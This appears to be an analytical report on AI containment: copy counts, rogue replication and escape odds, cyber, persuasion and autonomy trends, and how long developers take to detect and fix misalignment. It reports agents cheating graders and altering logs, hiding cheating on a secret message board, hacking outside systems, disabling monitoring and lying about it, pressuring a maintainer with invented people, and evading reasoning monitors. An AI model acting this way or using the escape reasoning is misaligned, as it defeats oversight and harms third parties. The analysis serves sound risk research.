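In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, if they were about as capable as people and outnumbered them. He assumed for the sake of argument that the systems would have this goal.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system already has the hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky assumed $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ operations a second for running, based on Cotra's earlier work. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies per chip.

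In an essay quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Amodei expected that developers could reuse the hardware that trained a model to run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Karnofsky's numbers were for a system built around 2036. According to Anthropic's Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If each copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second, as Karnofsky assumed, that much computation would run only 32,000 copies for a year. But developers now have large fleets of chips for serving customers. In late 2025, OpenAI's fleet performed about $10^{25}$ operations a day, enough to run 1.2 million copies at the same rate. So his conclusion that there would be very many copies looks sound, though it now depends on the computation available for serving customers rather than the amount used in training.

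Karnofsky thought a large population of AI copies would probably avoid being unplugged, either by finding hardware that was safe from shutdown, perhaps with human help, or by continuing to use a company's machines while appearing to work as normal. He also thought that deliberately running few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could multiply on hardware that other people own.

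His weaker premise is that the copies would coordinate. Even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between powerful systems. Karnofsky replied that systems trained in very similar ways have a reasonable chance of sharing many goals. This is more convincing for copies of one model than for models from rival companies, and one developer could run far fewer copies than the worldwide total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on an older Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for running models. OpenAI's total was 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the same shares held for the chips shipped through 2027, one developer could run between 1.5 and 13 million frontier agents.

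### Copies outside anyone's control

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined a different way the number of copies could become large. AI agents would escape their developer, earn money, and buy hardware to run more agents. The population would grow if it added copies faster than people shut them down.

Suppose each copy earns enough in a month to fund half of another copy, and authorities remove the equivalent of a fifth of the month's starting population. The population then grows 30% a month and doubles in about 2.6 months. If authorities removed more than half each month, it would shrink. METR found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population, and expected authorities to struggle to shut down agents scattered over many hidden sites.

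A lack of hardware probably wouldn't prevent more copies from running. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so other owners hold much of it. Stealing a model's weights may also be unnecessary. Epoch AI finds that the best model with downloadable weights is only six or seven months behind the best closed ones on tests of hacking ability.

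It looks more doubtful that escaped copies could sustain an income. They would compete with legitimate companies selling the same work at prices that fall 13-fold a year, partly because those companies' models keep improving. The escaped copies would be stuck with their original model unless they could train or steal a better one, so each copy would earn less and less. Crime might pay better, but it would also attract attention.

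The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests parts of this chain by dividing replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing copies on new hardware and keeping them running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks, and on nine when given the hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

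A model that can pass each of the four stages separately may still fail to complete all of them. If each stage worked 60% of the time, independently, all four would work in only 13% of attempts. But the tests date from 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The best models now have a horizon of about a working week, more than five doublings longer, so those tests are a poor guide to whether a model could replicate in December 2026.

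### The limits of adding copies

Copies help least with work that has to happen in order. If a fraction $f$ of a job can't be divided, $N$ copies speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/N}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't be divided among copies limits how much extra copies can speed it up. If that part is a tenth of the job, ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand copies only 9.9 times as fast. Winning someone's trust, or waiting to see how defenders react, also takes time that extra copies can't shorten.

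Anthropic's largest publicised team of agents worked on a problem that is easy to divide. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in ten years. CNN reported in October that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre considered the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the run is good evidence that a company can keep a thousand agents busy on one project, but weak evidence that the agents could have organised the work themselves.

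In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents behaved less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks, and traced much of this behaviour to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

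A developer who tests one instance may therefore underestimate what a thousand will do. The finding also hints at a weakness in large rogue populations, since agents that don't check each other's work would presumably make mistakes in an escape too. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied safety, and a team that is careless about safety could still be good at its task.

Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their chances of success aren't independent. If they were, and each of a thousand copies had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. But GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and running it a thousand times would probably not have solved most of those.

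More copies also mean more chances of getting caught. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of escaping and the same chance of being noticed before it can escape, and people stop every copy as soon as they notice one. The chance of an unnoticed escape rises from 0.1% with one copy to a peak of 25% with about 700, then falls below 1% with 5,000. If people stop only the copy they notice, the chance of an escape keeps rising with the number of copies.

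Large populations are also easier to detect because of the chips and power they need. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia benchmark figures of 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and about 61,000 per megawatt. At those rates, a thousand agents would need 17 or 18 chips and little more electricity than a few homes with electric heating. A million would need about 17,000 chips and 16 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 13,000 average American homes, which is hard to hide from a power company. On H200 chips, the previous generation, Wccftech gives 1.4 agents per chip, so a million would need about 700,000 chips. But none of this would expose misaligned copies inside a developer's own fleet, which already uses so much power that a thousand agents would make a negligible difference.

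The number of running copies also affects when the window opens. A failure that happens once in a million agent-hours would take a single copy 114 years to produce, on average, but a million copies would produce one every hour. Wide deployment can therefore reveal rare failures at a lower level of ability, if somebody notices one odd session among a million.

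## Do cyber, persuasion and autonomy give equal warning?

A misaligned system might resist containment by hacking its way onto other machines, persuading people to help it, or working alone for weeks while gathering resources. Researchers have measured the growth of hacking skills fairly well, but they have a good measure of growth for only part of the skill of autonomy and none for persuasion.

### Cyber task length

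The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability much as METR measures software ability, but with small tasks such as exploiting a weakness in a website, and usually at an 80% success rate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of eight months in 2025. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months for models since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That revision shortens the window for the 6.4-doubling gap in the main example from 51 months to 30.

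Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they had started a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI uses to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

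Independent estimates are close to AISI's. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, found a doubling time of roughly five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Without the 9.8-month figure, the estimates range from 4.7 to 5.7 months, which gives a window of 30 to 36 months for the same gap. All of these researchers use METR's method and would share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

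### From the July hack to "Critical"

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost from $429 to $168. An intermediate success rate would have been a useful warning, but none of the three models had one.

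OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity when it launched the model in mid-November, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. If the hack of Hugging Face in July was the visible early failure and Critical is the dangerous level, the warning period for cyber lasted about four months. It was shorter if GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level.

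A model with Critical capability is still some way from being uncontainable. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy, that the model's cyber safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave it a head start. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reported in August that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had found attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Beating defenders who are watching the network and disconnecting machines might take several more doublings, at about five months each, but nobody has measured how many.

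Models with downloadable weights have a separate deadline because nobody can recall them once they are released. AISI estimates that they lag the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, close to Epoch AI's figure. If that lag holds, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available to download between March and June 2027.

### How quickly a hack comes to light

Hacking leaves traces, and victims have a strong reason to look for them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, 12 days after the attack began. By comparison, intruders in the security firm Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed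 for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

This delay is short compared with a window of four months or more. But it may be unusually short because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and put less effort into hiding from Hugging Face's staff.

### More known flaws, but few used in attacks

The share of published software flaws that attackers are known to have used has stayed near 1.4%, although AI that is good at hacking might be expected to raise it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching.

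Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%. The share exploited must therefore have fallen, from about 1.8%, so a doubling of published flaws need not double the number exploited. Roughly 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others.

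Google's narrower count is more worrying. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports 141 exploited flaws in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers say attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and quickly attack machines that don't have them yet. VulnCheck's data also show the median time from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days to 80.

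The 1.4% is a poor statistic. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the published count has grown partly as more organisations gained the right to register flaws. Many of the flaws published this autumn are also too recent for attackers to have used yet.

These counts are reassuring about the damage so far but nearly useless as a warning. The exploited share did not rise in the year that models went from failing Zero Energy to solving it every time. The counts mostly record what human criminals chose to do, and a misaligned system needs only one working way to escape. Publishing a flaw helps defenders only once they have patched it, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems on 19 July through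 a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine.

### Persuasion experiments

A visible early failure of persuasion came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. People noticed the problem quickly because the flattery was absurd, but more skilful manipulation would be harder to detect.

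*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The team, led by AISI, had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by 15.9 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect remained after a month.

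Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised the effect by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to include many facts and pieces of evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and nearly a third of the checkable claims in the most persuasive set-up were false.

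Other experiments found effects of very different sizes. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that conversations with an AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) tested choices instead of opinions. People taking a quiz followed a model's steering 7.6 percentage points more often than that of humans paid to persuade them. All these experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so today's models may well be more persuasive.

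### Why persuasion has no doubling time

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasiveness. At that rate, going from 16 points to 32 would take ten billion times as much computation. But two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI had changed the post-training. A small open model trained for persuasion also became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on what developers train for, and it could jump without any rise in general capability.

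Persuasion also lacks a natural unit like task length. Opinion scales stop at 100 points, and the same model scores differently in Poland and the United States. Doubling the average shift in opinion doesn't double the danger either. Persuasion probably becomes dangerous when an AI can talk the people who control it into giving it access or leaving it switched on, and that depends less on the average person than on the most persuadable one. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of giving in, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. Experiments on strangers' political opinions provide little evidence about whether that 1% is realistic.

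Harm from persuasion is also hard to trace. The experiments could measure an effect because they had a control group, which doesn't exist in real life. People rarely know which conversation changed their minds. If an AI shifted a national vote by two points, the change would be hard to detect in opinion polls, which are often wrong by that much. University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum over about four months, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. The researchers did this deliberately, so it wasn't misalignment, but a misaligned system's comments would have looked the same, and nobody would have told the moderators.

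None of this supports an estimate in months. The persuasion window may have opened in April 2025, but its end cannot be dated because there is no measured rate or testable dangerous level.

### Autonomy, mostly seen from inside

The July incident was also a failure of autonomy. Agents that OpenAI was testing turned a file-sharing system into a message board, where METR and the research organisation Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, Forlini reports, and a lead agent assigned others to hide the cheating. The agents also acquired resources of a kind, as Axios reports that they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. Another model then used a key the agents had left behind to create a new administrator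 credential for itself.

In about late May, an internal team noticed the message board and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI understood what was happening on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting. People noticed the behaviour fairly quickly, and most of the delay came from failing to recognise how serious it was.

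Autonomy would plausibly become dangerous once an agent can obtain computing power and money, and keep running while people try to stop it. METR's software horizon covers long technical projects, and in the median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, the agent pursued one goal for nearly two days without help. Replication tests, described in the previous section, cover finding hardware and installing copies. Earning money has been studied less. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small office shop for about a month and it lost money, though newer models with better tools did better later that year. No published test combines all these abilities over several weeks while people try to shut the agent down, so resource acquisition has no measured doubling time.

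METR's time horizons still allow a rough estimate of the autonomy window, if it opened with the message board in late May 2026 and closes when models reach a horizon of one working month. In November the best models were 2.1 doublings short of that horizon. At the November rate they would reach it around the end of June 2027, making the window about 13 months long. This assumes that an agent able to finish a month-long software project could also pay its bills and evade a search, which may be quite wrong in either direction.

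Most warnings about autonomy come from tests and internal use because that is where agents get the most freedom. Developers run their strongest models internally first, often without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI gave some of the July agents far more room to reason than its products allow, and they behaved worst when they also had a task that might be impossible. Customers pay for every token and tend to stop an agent that is getting nowhere. The warnings can therefore come before release, but outsiders may hear of them late. Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

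### The three side by side

| | Cyber | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible early failure | Hugging Face hack, July 2026 | Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Agents' secret message board, May 2026 |
| Dangerous level | Critical rating, or beating active defenders | Talking its controllers into helping it | Gaining resources while people try to stop it |
| Doubling time | 4.7 to 5.7 months | Missing | 3.6 months for software tasks, missing for resource acquisition |
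| Time to come to light | 12 days | Days for the update, missing for subtler cases | About 8 weeks |
| Estimated window | About 4 months to Critical, missing to beating defenders | Missing | About 13 months, if a one-month software horizon is enough |

A system needs less capability to reach Critical than to survive a search, so the difference between four months and 13 months doesn't show that cyber is moving faster. The task-length measures suggest it is moving more slowly.

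### Combining the abilities

Let $t_c$, $t_p$ and $t_a$ be the dates at which cyber, persuasion and autonomy each reach a dangerous level. If any one of them is enough to make a system uncontainable, containment fails at

$$\min(t_c, t_p, t_a),$$

so the ability that gets there first sets the deadline. If a system needs all three, containment fails at

$$\max(t_c, t_p, t_a),$$

and the last to arrive sets it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that persuasion becomes dangerous 16 months after the first warning of any kind, autonomy after 24 months and cyber after 30. The window is 16 months under the first rule and 30 under the second.

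The choice of rule matters even more when the dates are uncertain. If each ability has an independent 30% chance of becoming dangerous within a year, the chance that at least one does is 66%, and the chance that all three do is under 3%. But the same models improve at all three, so the dates are not independent. If all three always became dangerous at the same time, both figures would be 30%.

Neither rule seems quite right. A system that can hack its way out doesn't also need to charm a guard, and one that can charm a guard may not need to hack. Either way, it then has to keep itself running. That suggests

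$$\max\bigl(t_a, \min(t_c, t_p)\bigr),$$

which gives 24 months in the example. Under this rule autonomy is the ability most worth watching, since containment cannot fail before it arrives. The important exception is a system persuasive enough that people choose to keep it running and pay for its hardware themselves. It would need very little autonomy, and persuasion alone would set the date.

### Do warnings carry over?

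In the same example, suppose the first visible persuasion failure comes in month 12. If any one ability is enough to break containment, people who respond only to persuasion failures have four months before that happens, while people who took the first cyber failure as a warning about AI in general have 16 months.

In 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the hack, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill addresses control of AI systems in general, not just hacking. That broader scope was a reasonable response, because the most informative part of the incident was the agents' aim. They were trying to get a passing score they hadn't earned, and they altered logs to get it. A model with that aim might also mislead a human supervisor.

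Evidence about capability carries over less well between domains. Cyber and autonomy rely on many of the same skills in writing code and following long plans, so progress in one is decent evidence of progress in the other. The persuasion experiments suggest that persuasion is much less connected to these skills, since general scale added little and targeted training added a lot. A jump on Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive the same model is.

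Practical responses also tend to address only the domain that prompted them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns organisations about cyber risk. OpenAI responded to the July hack with better monitoring and test environments that are harder to escape. The monitoring might also catch a model planning to manipulate someone, but the test environments would not stop it from persuading the engineer who controls the network.

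## How long does it take to diagnose and correct misalignment?

The six-month response lag in the earlier examples was only an illustration. In 2026, AI developers and testers published enough dates from real incidents to estimate parts of that lag.

The lag has four parts: noticing the misaligned act (detection), working out what produced it (diagnosis), changing the model or its training (repair), and checking that the change worked (verification). If they don't overlap, the total is

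$$L = L_{\text{detect}} + L_{\text{diagnose}} + L_{\text{repair}} + L_{\text{verify}}.$$

Dividing $L$ by the doubling time gives the lag in doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a three-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the frontier advances by a factor of about 1.8 before the correction is ready. By then, the developer may already have a much more capable model, which may or may not have the same fault.

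### Dates from the 2026 incidents

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The police case comes from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The last column converts the time from the act until the developer or tester told the people affected or the public into doublings, at 3.6 months per doubling.

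| Case | Act | Found | Others told | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board, which led to the Hugging Face attack | 12 May | Seen in late May, understood 20 July | 21 July | 0.6 |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 0.8 |
| Claude models break into three organisations | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 0.8 to 1.1 |
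| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties | January | August or later | August or later | At least 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | July | About two months later | Public report on 9 October | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 targets real people during an AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 0.1 |

In five of the six cases, more than half a doubling time passed before anyone outside heard of them. The delay is probably longer for misaligned acts in general, because the table can only include acts that somebody eventually found.

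### Slow detection and slow disclosure

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, by reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took at least 29 days to report the breach, and emailed an address for public tip-offs, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real, so the portal had stayed vulnerable while OpenAI knew about it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

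Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, while ending the second required only a decision to tell the agency. The pattern was reversed in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing but told Hugging Face and the public the day after it made the connection.

Fortune (2026) describes a case that OpenAI was slower to disclose, in which its agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board. CTech cites a Reuters report that company officials had known for weeks before the story became public. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. That practice works badly when misalignment affects a wiki whose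 operators don't read system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), though it may have been reasonable when misalignment stayed inside experiments.

OpenAI has since set up a disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch on 17 September. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, but took months to find or disclose them.

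Slow disclosure at one company can delay detection at another. Anthropic started reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, mainly because nobody had looked. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either.

That quick search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that turned out to have internet access, including the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and this search found no further incidents of similar severity.

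AISI detected the misbehaviour much faster. Its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. By then Mythos 5 had been misbehaving for up to three days. It had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI says a monitor built to watch the evaluation itself could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

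This kind of monitoring could cut detection from weeks to hours. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. But OpenAI tuned the system on the behaviour it had just investigated, so a new kind of misbehaviour might take longer to catch. Stopping a run also contains the model but doesn't correct it.

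### Finding the cause

On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity had crashed Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. The team blocked one route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had built another board and regained access to the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had repaired the server in about three days, but the repair achieved almost nothing because the team hadn't discovered that the agents were organising through it.

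*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools as what investigators need, and recommends that developers keep this material and provide it on request. Outsiders often have much less information. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 cases from public sources and notes that many are hard to interpret because details are scarce.

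OpenAI had all of this material and still took 37 days to publish a diagnosis after linking its agents to the attack. It identified four causes: cheating to get a better score, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The evidence for the second cause was strong. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The diagnosis came on 26 August, three and a half months (almost one doubling) after the first note on the board on 12 May.

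Anthropic's first diagnosis was quick but partly wrong. On 30 July, the company described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfigured test had given Claude internet access after Claude was told it had none. Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this.

To test that explanation, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The two models would probably need different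 corrections, even though both had broken into real systems during the same kind of test.

Anthropic had been somewhat reassured in July because a third model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran the model, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause.

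OpenAI also has unexplained cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, one of which falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, so it is still unknown how long the diagnosis will take.

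### Repairing the model or its training

The shortest repair on record set training back three days. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed the model addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and continued. This worked because staff caught the problem while it was forming. Once a model is trained and in use, there may be no convenient earlier version to return to.

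By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning) faster than it could check them. Starting in April, it froze changes to them for about a month (0.3 of a doubling), rebuilt the system behind them, and flagged more than 10% for faults such as rewarding cheating or setting impossible tasks. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. After the July disclosures, the company paused higher-risk environments for several more weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

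Anthropic has experimental evidence that training environments were a sensible place to look for the cause. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly. This shows that bad environments can produce such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think they explain all of it.

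Developers can also reduce misbehaviour without changing the model. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the cybersecurity test more than a hundredfold. Adding such safeguards is a good stopgap and much faster than retraining, but they work only where they are installed, and the July agents ran without them.

A lag spans fewer doublings if the developer stops making its models more capable while it works on the repair. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after the attack, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The pause gave the company time to catch up with its own models, but rivals could keep advancing theirs.

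### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

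OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news, or a little under half a doubling. That would be an impressively short repair time, but it's not publicly clear whether GPT-6.2 is a retrained GPT-6.1 or came from work already under way. OpenAI also presumably found the faults some time before the press did.

The test results are mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one. GPT-6.2 took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, which suggests some progress on staying within its task. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, but this again corrects the system around the model rather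 than the model itself.

A comparison with GPT-6 Astra can show that GPT-6.2 is acceptable by the older model's standard, but not how much of GPT-6.1's deception has gone or whether OpenAI ever found the cause. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also reports two findings that make a good test score harder to trust: the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

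If the November release counts as the correction for the faults behind the July attack, the whole lag ran from 12 May to mid-November, or about six months. That is 1.7 doublings, which happens to match the illustrative figure. OpenAI said in August that it was building new alignment training into its next generation of models, but it hasn't shown that the original faults are gone.

### Checking that the repair worked

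Rare faults take many runs to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently, the chance that $N$ runs all go well is $(1-p)^N$. To get that chance below 5%, testers need about

$$N \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

clean runs. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. Showing with 95% confidence that a new model does better would take about 70,500 clean runs. If each lasted ten hours, the length of the shortest run among Anthropic's incidents, and a thousand ran at once, the check would take a month.

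Developers have sometimes allowed far less time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before giving its agents wider internal use. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. In 24 hours, testers cannot observe a fault that develops over a 34-hour run, even if they run many copies in parallel.

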